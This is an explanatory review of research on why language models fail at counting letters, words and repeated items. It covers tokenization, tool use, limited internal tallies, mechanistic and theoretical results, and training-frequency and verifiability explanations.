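If tokens cause letter-counting errors, showing a model the separate letters should reduce them. Xu and Ma tested this in *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) with GPT-4o and eight open models, most with 7 to 9 billion weights. Using 500 English words, they asked how often a letter occurs in a word, whether a string of letters is part of it, how long it is and how many different letters it has. These questions are all about letters within a word, so the results are only indirect evidence about counting words. When simply asked how often a letter occurs, GPT-4o was right 82.4% of the time and the open models between 27% and 61%.

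Xu and Ma then put dashes, spaces or commas between the letters, and in a separate test made the tokenizer treat each letter as its own token. None of these changes helped all the models, and using one token per letter left accuracy about the same or lower. They concluded that tokenization does not cause the failures.

That conclusion goes too far. Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, object that inserted characters make the input longer and unlike anything in the model's training, which could cancel out any benefit. Forcing the input into single letters avoids the extra characters but is just as unfamiliar to the model. A model that receives separate letters may still have to count them in one pass. Xie and Lee cite earlier experiments in which separate letters together with written reasoning raised letter-counting accuracy from under 10% to between 90% and 98%. If the models lacked both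 separate letters and working space, supplying only one might well change nothing.

Uzan and Pinter drew 175,000 unaltered strings of 4 to 10 characters from a large text collection and asked seven models, none newer than 2024, to reply with only a number. The models counted a given letter correctly 77% of the time on average. Accuracy had almost no correlation with the number of tokens in the word (−0.05). It correlated more strongly with the word's length (−0.21) and most strongly with how often the letter occurred (−0.31). SyntaxBench had left open whether words with many tokens are hard because of the tokens or because of their length, and for counting, these results suggest length. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result across 39 model configurations. Word length still correlated clearly with performance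 when the number of tokens was held constant (−0.45), but the number of tokens correlated only weakly with performance when length was held constant (−0.11).

Encoding does matter for finding a letter's position. The models in CharBench correctly located a letter's last occurrence only 32% of the time. For GPT-4o, the best of them, the length of the token containing the letter was the strongest predictor of a mistake. Models are apparently better at identifying which letters a long token contains than at locating them within it. This would also help explain why even thinking models did badly in SyntaxBench at extracting a passage by character position.

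None of this rules out a more general effect of tokens. All seven models in CharBench had learned language from tokens, so comparing their results on different words cannot show how well they would count if they had learned from letters. Sims and Foster (2025), in *StochasTok*, come closer to testing this by randomly splitting tokens into smaller pieces during training, so that a model sometimes sees what a token is made of. Models trained this way became substantially better at counting letters and finding strings inside words, and existing models also improved after a later round of the same training. So tokens do seem to make spelling harder to learn, even though the way a particular word splits is a weak predictor of whether a trained model will miscount its letters.

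Xu and Ma rejected two further explanations, on thinner evidence. The first was that models have seen too little text at the level of single letters. To test it, they spelled out film reviews and short messages letter by letter and asked for the sentiment. Accuracy fell only slightly and stayed well above chance. But a model can tell that a spelled-out review is favourable by recognising a few words, which takes no counting. The second explanation was model size. They tested a theory that the width of the network limits counting, which predicts more errors in words with more distinct letters, but did not compare small and large versions of one model. They found no such pattern, though accuracy fell once words had more than about ten letters in total.

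### Training in mathematics and programming

Xu and Ma also compared general models with related ones that had extra training in mathematics, theorem proving or programming, including Qwen2 Math and CodeGemma. The specialised models counted no better. But when the researchers asked the programming models for Python code instead of an answer, the code solved the counting tasks correctly. These models could write the right procedure as a program but did not follow it when they answered in words.

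Defenders of this view can reply that the mathematics models answered too quickly. Training in mathematics doesn't reveal the spelling of tokens, and it helps with counting only if the model works through the word before giving a number. Llama 3, for example, counted two a's in "confusable" when it had to give just a number. When asked to reason first, it wrote the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. Every reasoning method that Xu and Ma tried improved accuracy, and GPT-4o came close to 100%. Their standard set-up also limited answers to 128 tokens, which is enough to spell out a word but may have cut off a mathematics model that reasons at length.

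This reply defends only part of the explanation. In the open-ended tests, the specialised models were free to spell the word out within those 128 tokens. They had some working space and often didn't use it, so a lack of space cannot be the whole reason they failed.

Xu and Ma trained Llama 3 on 10,000 examples of counting a letter, with the reasoning written out, and its accuracy on that task rose from 34.6% to 70.4%. But its accuracy fell from 74.6% to 64.4% on word length and from 57.8% to 35.0% on the number of different letters in a word. If the model had only lacked the habit of writing out its steps, its accuracy on these two tasks should have improved as well.

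### Why models don't always use a counting script

Current models that can run code do well even on counting problems much harder than a word count. *Seeing vs. Counting* (November 2026) tested a model on counting structures in grid diagrams, such as the ways to pair up neighbouring points. With code, it got 93% right from the picture and 96% from a text version of the diagram. As the grids grew, it switched from listing every possibility to more efficient methods.

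In many cases a model does not use a script because it has no code tool, so it can write the program but cannot run it. When a tool is available, the model still has to recognise that the request calls for one. A request for 200 words about the sea looks like a writing task and does not mention computation.

*Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this choice matters. One of its 14 tasks was to count a letter in a long word and give its positions.

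| Condition | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone, no code tool | 24% | 7% |
| Instruction to answer in text | 71% | 78% |
| Instruction to answer with code | 100% | 100% |
| Code tool available, model free to choose | 89% | 87% |

Both models could solve the task every time with code, but they lost more than ten percentage points when the choice was theirs.

With the code tool available, GPT-4o correctly multiplied small numbers in text and very large ones with code. It made mistakes on numbers in between, which it multiplied in text although they were already too large for it to do so reliably. Chen and colleagues call this overconfidence. The weaker GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 switched to code as soon as the problems became slightly complex and made no mistakes. Counting 200 words may fall in the same middle range, where a task looks easy enough to do without code, but the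 study did not test this.

Answering with code can make a model less accurate. In the game of 24, the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to make 24. When the researchers told GPT-4o to answer with code, its success rate fell from 17% to 5%, because it often guessed an equation and wrote a program to calculate the result, instead of one that searched for a solution.

Some models fail to call a tool even when they have an internal sign that they need it. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, gave four small open models 4,000 arithmetic problems. They counted a calculator as necessary for a problem if the model got it wrong at least once in ten tries without one. When the models were given a calculator, they made the wrong choice about whether to use it on between 26.5% and 54.0% of the problems. Llama-3.1-8B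 called the calculator on only about a quarter of the problems where it needed one. Qwen3-8B did so on about three-quarters, but also called it on nearly half of the problems it could reliably solve alone.

The researchers could often predict from a model's internal signals whether it needed the calculator. In the two models they traced case by case, most wrong decisions occurred even though this signal was correct. The signal for needing the calculator had become almost unrelated to the signal for calling it by the last layers, which determine the next token. When they used the first signal to force or block the call, the share of wrong decisions fell from 41.6% to 9.4% in Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. These are small models doing arithmetic, so the figures may not apply to a leading model of late 2026 counting words.

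Training can also push models towards using tools too often. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) points out that common training methods reward a correct final answer without penalising tool calls. A call then increases the expected reward even if it raises the chance of being right by only one in ten thousand. By that logic, a model trained this way on exact word counts should learn to run a script for nearly every count, however short the text.

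## The view that models keep a limited tally instead of following a counting rule

Dai and Fan (May 2026), in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, argue that tokens and a lack of working space are not the whole problem, because a model that could see every item and reason at any length still could not count past some limit. In their view, a language model counts with a limited internal tally, much as a person counts on their fingers. Its answers match those of someone following the rule "add one for each item" until the tally runs out, and then it guesses.

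### Counting identical symbols until the model fails

The test shows a model a row of identical symbols, such as "a, a, a, a", and asks for the number of a's and nothing else. The models had no tools. Dai and Fan began with 16 rows of random lengths within 20% of 32 items and calculated the average error:

average error = (sum of |answer − true count| over the 16 rows) / (16 × 32)

If the average error was below 5%, the researchers moved on to longer rows. After a failure, they searched between the longest length the model had passed and the shortest it had failed. The lengths were random, so a model that always answered 32 would be off by about 10% on average and fail. All 126 model variants reached a limit far below the amount of text they can take in.

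A 5% tolerance still accepts many wrong answers on long rows. In a later version of the study, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), Dai and Fan accepted only exact answers. They tested each length once, starting from a single item, and defined a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it is right more often than wrong. Across 205 models, the median capacity was 50 items. The highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with thinking on. The median rose from 27 for models released in 2024 to 56 for those released in 2026, while the amount of text a typical model can take in grew about eightfold. Newer models do not always count further. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 620, but Opus 4.7 only about 157.

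This test does not require the model to know how any token is spelled. The right answer is the number of items, not the number of tokens, and Dai and Fan checked how each tokenizer divides the rows. Across 11 combinations of symbol and separator and 16 models, the number of tokens per item explained only about 1% of the variation within each model. The look of the row still mattered. Claude Sonnet 5 counted up to 89 a's separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§). A person who knew how to count would hardly notice the difference, so this is some evidence that the model does not follow an abstract counting rule.

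In the later study, accuracy typically fell more abruptly than it would if models followed the rule but had a small, constant chance of slipping at each item. A model with that flaw that was right half the time at 100 items would be right 80% of the time at 32 items and 20% of the time at 232, a decline spread over 200 items. The models tested typically went from above 80% to below 20% over a stretch about a tenth as long as their capacity, or some 10 items for a capacity of 100. In the first study, many answers past the limit jumped to round numbers such as 500, 1,000 or 2,000, whatever the true count. About 5% of all replies contained no valid single number.

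Models that process images have a similar limit. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash counted dots reliably up to about 150 and undercounted larger numbers, while the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B was reliable only up to six.

### Thinking and a second task

Thinking removes nearly all mistakes in counting the letters of a short word. For rows of identical symbols, the later study compared 77 models with thinking on and off and found a median change in capacity of zero, although the typical model produced 224 times as many tokens with thinking on. Thinking ought to have raised the limit, since it lets a model write the total down.

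| Model | Counting capacity, thinking off | Counting capacity, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 445 | 404 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August 2026) | 36 | at least 96 |

A single measurement can differ from a repeat by 20% to 30%, so the smaller gaps in the table are weak evidence of a difference. The gain for DeepSeek V4 Pro is real, and several other DeepSeek models gained as much or more. In 16 of the 77 pairs, the thinking version ran out of tokens before it clearly lost count. Giving those models four times as many tokens raised the median change only from zero items to one.

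The models' written reasoning suggests why thinking helped so little. Dai and Fan examined 697 pieces of reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, and in 434 of them the answer did not follow from the visible working. Some models copied the row out with numbers and counted the copy, which could run well past the end of the original or stop at a round total. Others chose an answer before they started counting. Correct answers did not always come from the working either. One model stopped its written count at 93 and wrote that it would "settle on 198 as my count", which was the correct total.

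A row of identical items is unusually hard to count in writing because nothing distinguishes one item from the next. After a model writes "93", nothing in the text shows which "a" in the row was the 93rd, so the model cannot return to that point and continue. A person could mark the spot with a pencil, but the model can only add text after the row. The countdown prompt, which makes a model print a number before every word it writes, works so well for exact lengths because each number is next to the word it counts.

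Dai and Fan also looked for signs that counting shares a limited resource with other tasks. In the first study, GPT-5.4 mini counted between 32 and 96 markers while answering a test question. Reasoning and coding questions increased its counting errors more than irrelevant code of the same length did. Keeping a second count interfered less, which would be surprising if the shared resource were a tally. Dai and Fan concluded that the complexity of the other task matters most.

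A later test of the same idea, with five runs per condition on two other models, weakened this evidence. Following a chain of links lowered Claude Sonnet 5's capacity to 67% of its usual value. Applying a rule to a grid lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's capacity to 81%, but a control text of the same length lowered it to 91%, and the difference was too small to be sure of. Another task had seemed to cut capacity by 36% and 28% in single runs, but the effect disappeared over five runs.

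### Inside Gemma 3 27B

Google publishes the weights of Gemma 3 27B, so researchers can record and alter the signals inside the network while it runs. The model correctly counted rows of up to 26 a's but miscounted a row of 27. As the rows grew longer, it soon began repeating answers such as 60 and, later, 100.

Dai and Fan looked for the count in the network's signals just before it answered. Using the rows that the model had counted correctly, they found a direction in these signals, at four different depths, along which the value rose steadily with the true count. At the length where the answers went wrong, this pattern broke down, and the probability of the correct number fell towards that of other candidate answers and sometimes below it. The model was therefore not just miswriting a count it still had.

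The researchers tested where the count affects the answer by taking signals from rows of 1 to 26 items and inserting them while the model processed a row of 10. Replacing the signals at the final position changed the answer only in late layers, around layer 51 of 62. Replacing them at the positions of the a's had a stronger effect, in the middle layers, around layer 31. The count apparently builds up along the row in the middle layers and moves to the final position shortly before the model answers. On rows past the limit, however, shifting the signal to the value for the correct count did not reliably correct the answer.

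The later study examined six other open models and revised part of this account. Past the limit, no layer gave an exact count, but the models still held rough information about the length of the row. In the early layers, the signal still rose with the true count, though in five of the models only 30% to 50% as steeply as before. In the last layers, it fell as the count rose.

In another experiment from the later study, researchers replaced the signals for the last 8 to 12 items of a row with those from a row of a different length, then let the row continue. The final answer matched a count continued from the other row's total in 10 of 13 cases for the small open model gpt-oss-20b, and in 9 of 20 for Gemma 4 26B. So at least some of the time, the models kept a tally, adding one for each new item to whatever total was already there. Within its range, a tally like this does what the rule "add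 one for each item" requires.

### What the mathematics rules out

*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known theoretical results on this question. A transformer is the type of network behind nearly all current language models. The results involve three quantities: d, how many numbers the network uses to represent each token; m, how many different tokens there are; and n, the length of the text.

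Attention combines information from earlier tokens by averaging it, and an average does not reveal how many things went into it. If every item has the same representation v, then

(v + v + … + v) / n = v

whether there are five items or 500. A network that knew nothing about the position of its tokens could therefore work out proportions but not counts. Real models do receive information about position, so the obstacle is not absolute.

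One way to count is to give each kind of token its own coordinate and average over the sequence. In "a a b b a c c d a", the average in the coordinate for a is 4/9, and multiplying by the length, 9, gives 4. This method is exact if the number of coordinates, d, is at least as large as the number of kinds of token, m. If m is larger than d, the tokens' representations overlap and distort each other's totals. Once m is at least 2d, the error on some texts grows at least in proportion to √n, where n is the length of the text.

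A network can also attend only to the tokens that match the one it is counting. If there are c matches, each receives a weight of 1/c, and the network has to turn that fraction back into c. This gets harder as c grows, because neighbouring counts give nearly the same fraction:

1/c − 1/(c + 1) = 1 / (c(c + 1))

The gap is about 0.009 at c = 10, 0.0001 at c = 100 and 0.000001 at c = 1,000. Yehudai and colleagues prove that the part of the network that does this conversion must grow in proportion to the length of the text, so a network of fixed size eventually lacks the precision it needs.

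They also prove a more general limit. For a network with L layers and H attention units in each, there is always a text with N copies of one token on which

error ≥ N/2 − (H·K₁·K₂)^L · R / (m^(1/d) − 1)

K₁ and K₂ limit how much each part of a layer can magnify a difference, and R limits the size of the token representations. The proof relies on the fact that when many tokens share few coordinates, two of them must have very similar representations. If two texts differ only in which of these two tokens is repeated N times, the correct answers are N apart, but the network gives nearly the same answer for both, so it must be wrong by nearly N/2 on at least one of them.

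For a fixed network, the right-hand side of the inequality grows with N, so no such network can count correctly at every length. But the inequality gives little indication of the lengths at which real models fail. For example, it rules out exact counts only beyond about 3 trillion items for a network with 32 layers that can each at most double a difference, 4,096 numbers per token, 128,000 kinds of token and representations no larger than 1. The results on vocabulary size also fit poorly with a row made of a single symbol and a separator. In their later study, Dai and Fan note that no theoretical result predicts or forbids counting at any particular length.

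Experiments by Yehudai and colleagues suggest that where a real model fails depends heavily on its training. Small transformers that had learned to count in sequences of 50 tokens failed badly on longer ones. The researchers also asked four pretrained models with 2 to 4 billion weights to give counts immediately. All made larger errors on longer sequences, but Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, which had been trained on much more code, mathematics or artificial logic data, did far better than Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. Yehudai and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the architecture, but the fact that errors grew with length in four small models does not rule out that better training would raise the limit.

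Written intermediate steps change the theory considerably. To count one item at a time, a model has to repeat

new total = old total + 1

once for each item. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) points out that a network with a fixed number of layers can perform only so many of these steps before it answers. If it writes down each total, however, it can count perfectly under ideal assumptions. One of those assumptions is that the model can always find the next item, which is exactly what a row of identical symbols makes difficult. When Yehudai and colleagues let Gemma 2 reason step by step, it still failed on long sequences, partly because it lost its place and added items that were not there.

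### How Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps track of a line

Gurnee and colleagues give the most detailed account of a tally inside a commercial model. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines, and traced where its running character count comes from and how the model uses it to end a line.

The count starts from the tokens, whose representations already reflect how many characters they contain. In the first layer, several attention units roughly estimate how many tokens have passed since the last line break. Each unit multiplies its estimate by an average length of about four characters and corrects the result if the recent tokens were unusually long or short. No single unit covers the whole line, so the network adds their estimates. Five units in the first layer account for 93% of the variation in the character count, and eleven units across the first two layers account for 97%.

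The network stores this count in ten overlapping signals rather than as one steadily growing quantity. Together the signals cover lines of up to 150 characters, and those for later positions each respond to a wider range of positions. The tally is therefore less precise for large counts. Animal brains represent numbers in a similar way.

The network also measures the distance between earlier line breaks, which gives it the line width. Other attention units compare this width with the current count and respond as the end of the line approaches. One of them responds in much the same way with five characters left as with 17. The network tells such distances apart by combining several units that respond most strongly at different distances.

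Finally, the model compares the space left with the length of the word it is about to write:

characters left − length of the next word ≥ 0

If this holds, the word fits. The network represents the two quantities in nearly independent directions, so a simple dividing line can separate "fits" from "does not fit". On real text, a three-dimensional version of this dividing line scored 0.91 at identifying where line breaks belonged, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

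The researchers used their knowledge of the mechanism to disrupt it. In listings of changes to computer code, the characters "@@" can mark a point from which to start counting. When the researchers inserted them into ordinary prose, some of the attention units responded to them partly as they would to a line break, and the model no longer predicted the actual line break correctly. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly symbols used in code.

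This tally resembles the one that Dai and Fan describe because it is approximate, has a limited range and depends on the surface of the text. But the model applies the same comparison to any line width from 15 to 150 characters, and it adapts to a new width by the third line. It is therefore applying a general rule to a limited tally, which shows that the two are compatible.

Researchers have found similar mechanisms in open models, with some differences. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested several model families on 1,000 documents with lines of 150 characters. GPT-2 models predicted only 12% to 20% of the line breaks, compared with 71% to 78% for Gemma 2 models. Size alone does not explain the gap, because the small Pythia-410m got 64% right and the larger GPT-2 XL only 20%. T-Tech suggests that the training text matters more. The character count was readable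 in the models' internal signals. It was clearest in layers 3 to 18, whereas in Claude it appears in the first two layers. T-Tech did not alter these signals, so its results do not show that the models use them.

Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, studied four other quantities in Gemma 2 and Qwen3 models, including indentation and the depth of nested brackets. They found the same neat structure where a model could work out the quantity from individual tokens. Where it had to combine information from many positions or extract the quantity from meaning, the representation was more complicated or had no clear order. Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, tracked how the structure formed in a small network trained on line breaks. It appeared quite suddenly, when the network began to place line breaks accurately,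 and removing it did increasing damage from then on.

To break lines, a model needs to look only one word ahead. To write exactly 200 words without markers, it would similarly need to track how much of the whole answer remains. Gurnee and colleagues mention earlier research on how networks, including LSTMs, which predate transformers, control the length of their output. Their own results show only that a model can track the distance to a limit over a single line.

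### Does losing count mean that there is no rule?

In May 2026, Dai and Fan concluded from their results that models are "incapable of stably executing simple learned rules" and that the appearance of rule-following is an illusion. They reasoned that the counting rule is the same for the 500th item as for the fifth, so a model that followed it would not suddenly fail at 50.

The same reasoning would show that people cannot follow rules either. People recognise up to about three items at a glance and count larger groups step by step. Someone counting 300 identical letters on a page without pointing would probably lose their place, but nobody would conclude that they didn't know how to count. A person counting on their fingers also follows a rule, but is limited to ten fingers. People usually notice when they have lost count and start again, whereas the models often gave a confident round number.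 Failing to notice the error is a serious weakness in practice, but it does not show that the models weren't following a rule before they made it.

The later study has better evidence against the sweeping conclusion. Dai and Fan gave three models other tasks that repeat the same kind of step many times, but with a distinct word or number attached to each step. Claude Sonnet 5, with a counting capacity of 89, followed chains of about 300 links ("this word points to that word") and kept a running total through at least 320 additions and subtractions. GPT-5.6 Terra, with a capacity of 115, worked through 320 changes of state in a simple imaginary machine with 97% accuracy. The comparison was less favorable for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which lost its running total after 276 changes but could count 352 identical items. These models can follow a simple rule for hundreds of steps when they can write down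 where they are.

Even some of the wrong counts suggest that the model follows a counting procedure. When Gemini 3.7 Flash went past its limit, 32 of its 47 errors were exactly 100 too low. When researchers asked only for the last digit of the count, it was right in 233 of 240 tests with rows of up to 479 items. If the model had reached the end of a limited tally and started guessing, it should have got the last digit right only about one time in ten. An error of exactly 100 is more like that of a person who counts carefully but forgets which hundred they have reached. The model reasons in writing before it answers, so the slip may happen there.

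Dai and Fan have since moderated their position. They now treat counting as a possible measure of how well a model tracks something that changes at every step and is not written anywhere in the text. They say they have not shown that counting is necessary or sufficient for longer tasks.

A model can also give a wrong answer even when its internal signals contain the correct count. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked seven open models how many items there were in lists of 3 to 15. Qwen 2.5 32B was right every time on lists of ten common words but only 5% of the time on lists of eleven, where it usually answered 12. When the models were wrong, a simple classifier could still read the correct number from their internal signals in 85% to 96% of cases, compared with about 7% by chance. All seven models found lists of random letters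 and digits easier than lists of common words, although the random items took about four times as many tokens each.

When Ait Hou and colleagues asked three models to list the items before giving the total, accuracy rose to between 97% and 100%. The models had enough information to answer correctly, but asking for the total directly did not reliably produce the right answer. The classifier's results do not prove that the models use the count it reads. The classifier was trained on lists of up to ten items, and it gave about ten for every longer list.

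Gemma 2 27B, one of several models in both this study and the later one by Dai and Fan, could count 21 identical a's but miscounted about 60% of the lists of 3 to 15 common words. These lists were shorter than its counting capacity, so the limit of its tally cannot explain the errors.

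## The view that training data and rewards decide where models are strong

A change in training may explain why Claude Opus 4.7 lost count of identical items so much sooner than its predecessor, which a limited tally does not explain. Some researchers attribute the whole pattern of language models' strengths and weaknesses to training. Their view has two versions, one for each main stage of training. In the first, a model that learned by predicting text does best when the task and the correct answer are common in text. In the second, reinforcement learning makes a model strong wherever a program can check the answers and a laboratory has chosen to train it.

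### Common answers and rare ones

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, reasoned that years of internet text should leave traces even in tasks that have nothing to do with guessing the next word. A language model looks for the most probable output given its input. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to two factors:

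P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well a candidate answer fits the input, and the second how common that answer is in general. If a task has only one correct answer, the first factor should be enough to identify it, because that factor is zero for every wrong answer. But a network's estimates are never that exact, so several candidates remain possible, and the more common ones have an advantage.

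Suppose a list has 29 words, and the evidence the model extracts from it favors 29 over 30 by a ratio of 5 to 4. If "30" is three times as common in text as "29", the overall ratio becomes 5 to 12, and the model answers 30. These ratios are invented, but GPT-4 made this kind of mistake in one of the paper's examples, where it got a count of 30 right and a count of 29 wrong.

The researchers gave 11 tasks to five models: Gemini 1.0, Llama 3, Claude 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and answered plain requests without thinking at length or running code, so the results may not apply to newer models. One task was to count the words in lists of 1 to 100 words. Accuracy often jumped at multiples of 10. GPT-4's accuracy correlated more strongly with how common the correct number is in text (0.84) than with the number's size (0.70), as did Claude 3's (0.85 and 0.66). These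 two correlations are hard to separate because small numbers are also more common, so the jumps at multiples of 10 are better evidence that how common a number is affects accuracy.

Those jumps can appear even if a model counts no better at 30 than at 29, because a model that answers 30 whenever a list looks about that long will be right at 30 without counting. The models that Dai and Fan tested in 2026 also favoured round numbers once they had passed their limit. The two explanations fit together here because the limit of the tally determines when the exact count fails, while the frequency of numbers in text influences which wrong answer the model gives.

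Experiments on ciphers separate the effects more cleanly. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13 and used online to hide spoilers and puzzle hints, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". GPT-4 decoded 51% of rot-13 messages when the hidden sentence was an ordinary one, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", but only 13% when it was a jumble of unlikely words. When the researchers changed one word of an ordinary sentence before encoding it, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original word more often than the one actually in the message. For example, GPT-4 wrote that names were "changed for security reasons" when the message said "chanted". The same tendency may also lead a model to answer the familiar version of an altered riddle.

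The size of the shift mattered even more. Rot-13 is over 100 times as common on the web as rot-12, although the two are equally hard to decode. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common, but less than 3% at every other shift. It decoded one message with a shift of 10, about a doctor of humanities who had founded a newspaper, as "To be or not to be". Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, so it may have learned something closer to a general method, but its accuracy still peaked at 13.

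Other tasks showed similar gaps for GPT-4.

| Task | What the researchers varied | Accuracy, common version | Accuracy, rare version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a rot-13 message | The correct answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | The correct answer | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | The correct answer | 83% | 2% |
| Encode a sentence in rot-13 | The sentence supplied | 21% | 11% |
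| Translate into Pig Latin | The variant of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |

The input's frequency usually made little difference. The exception was the task of giving a public figure's date of birth. Nobody can work that out from a name, so a model had to have seen it in training.

Tokens cannot explain the gap between rot-12 and rot-13, because both require the same knowledge of spelling, and all five models did well on a separate spelling test. Lack of working space does not fully explain the gap either. When GPT-4 decoded step by step, its accuracy rose substantially, but it still did better on common shifts and common sentences.

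McCoy and colleagues argue only that some tasks are harder than others for these models, not that the models cannot do them. They accept that any system that learns statistics from text would probably show such effects. They also accept that people do better on tasks they have practised, though they suspect that practice affects people less than it affects models.

### The same tests on a reasoning model

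*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, October 2024) repeated some of the tests, but not the word-counting one, on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. The model did much better than its predecessors, but its accuracy still depended on how probable the answer was. When decoding shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

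By contrast, o1 at first did almost equally well on common and rare tasks. It scored 100% at forming an acronym from the first letters of a list of words, and 99.9% at the much rarer task of using the second letters. Scores this close to perfect can hide a difference in difficulty, and o1 used far more thinking tokens for the second letters. The researchers therefore made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was noticeably better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. It also decoded rot-13 better than rot-12 when the hidden sentences were improbable.

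Training in reasoning thus removed most of the penalty for unusual tasks but less of the penalty for unusual answers. McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The model's reasoning is generated text, so it may tend towards common phrases as the answers do. The model may also choose between lines of reasoning partly by how plausible their answers look. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users, so the researchers could not check either idea.

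No one appears to have published a replication on the leading models of 2025 or 2026, and it is unclear how much of the effect remains. A model that can run code can easily avoid the effect, since a short program decodes all 25 shifts equally well.

### A puzzle solver that fails on easy puzzles

Large models are trained on so much text that outsiders can rarely say which tasks it covered. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, avoided this problem by training a small model of the same type as ChatGPT on a single task, the 15 puzzle. The player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid with one empty square until they are in order. Bhatia had a conventional algorithm solve a million randomly scrambled boards, turned each solution into a "sentence", and trained the model only on these sentences. The first 16 tokens described the starting board,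 each further token named the tile to move next, and a full stop marked the end.

On 3,000 new boards, the model matched the algorithm's moves exactly in 2,996 cases and found a different solution in two more. It could not have memorised the answers, because the training boards covered only about 0.00001% of the puzzle's more than 10 trillion possible arrangements.

Then Bhatia gave it a board one move from being solved. The model made a few moves and lost by trying to move a tile that could not move. When given a board that was already solved, it again kept playing and lost. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

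Only about one in three million randomly scrambled boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training puzzles would most likely include none that easy. But every solution in the training data passed through a board one move from the end, so the model had practised the last move a million times. It had always done so at the end of a long solution, never with such a board as the starting position. A person who can solve a scrambled board does not need separate practice to finish one that is almost solved.

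The causes discussed so far aren't needed to explain this failure. Each tile has its own token, the model writes its moves down one at a time, and an almost solved board requires no long count. The choice of training examples was enough to make the model play expertly on hard puzzles and fail on trivial ones. The model was also trained without reinforcement learning, so imitation alone can produce uneven abilities.

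It is harder to say whether large models fail for the same reason, because they learn from far more varied text, which includes many easy tasks. They may lack knowledge that people seldom write down because it is so obvious, such as the fact that a car has to be at the car wash before it can be washed there. But the numbers from one to ten are very common in text, and some models still miscounted lists of 11 common words. A mistake on an easy question therefore does not by itself show that such questions were missing from the training data.

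### What a program can check and what laboratories choose to train

Language models have become better at mathematics and programming than most of the people whose writing they learned from, which imitation does not easily explain. Karpathy's explanation starts with the later stage of training, in which a model practises and receives rewards. In *Verifiability*, a post from November 2025, he argues that programmers could automate a task with earlier software if they could specify the steps, whereas AI developers can automate one if they can verify the result. The model has to be able to restart the task, make many attempts, and receive an automatic score for each. Mathematics, code and puzzles with definite answers meet these conditions, so progress there is fast. Karpathy expects slower progress in creative work, strategic work and tasks that depend on common sense, where models have to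 rely on weaker methods such as imitation, or on skills carrying over from the tasks they practised.

In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, published a month later, he wrote that abilities "spike" near tasks with checkable answers. He also wrote that he had lost trust in benchmarks, because their answers must be checkable too, so a laboratory can train on very similar tasks. A high score may then show only that the laboratory has made the model strong at that kind of task.

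Karpathy later added a second condition. In a talk published in April 2026 with *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, he described the pattern as "some combination of 'verifiable' plus 'labs care.'" He said companies build more training environments for valuable skills such as programming, and have probably left out many checkable tasks that would earn them little. An AI-written summary posted with the transcript expresses this as a formula that multiplies verifiability, training attention, data coverage and economic value. The formula does not appear in the talk, and the post gives no measurements for any of the four factors.

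An example from his own experience contrasts two abilities within programming. Coding agents wrote large amounts of working software for him, but they could not simplify microGPT, a very small program he had written to teach how language models work. He suspects their training included no good reward for clean, simple code. A test can easily check whether a program runs, but not whether it is elegant. This is one person's experience, but it supports the theory better than a comparison between programming and an unrelated skill would.

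Another of Karpathy's examples is weaker. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports that he contrasted ChatGPT's voice mode, which stumbles over simple questions, with OpenAI's coding agent, which can restructure a whole code base in an hour. These products run on different models, and Karpathy himself said the voice mode was outdated. The contrast explains why people disagree about AI, but it does not show that any single model has uneven abilities.

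### Did extra data make GPT-4 better at chess?

Karpathy used chess as an example of how much a model's abilities depend on a laboratory's choices. He said that GPT-4 played far better than GPT-3.5 because OpenAI had added a large amount of chess to the pretraining data, and that he believed this was public information.

An appendix to OpenAI's paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) confirms that GPT-4's pretraining data included written records of chess games. OpenAI included only games by players with an Elo rating of at least 1800, roughly the level of a strong club player. The appendix does not give the number of games or describe GPT-3.5's data, so it does not establish that OpenAI added chess between the two models.

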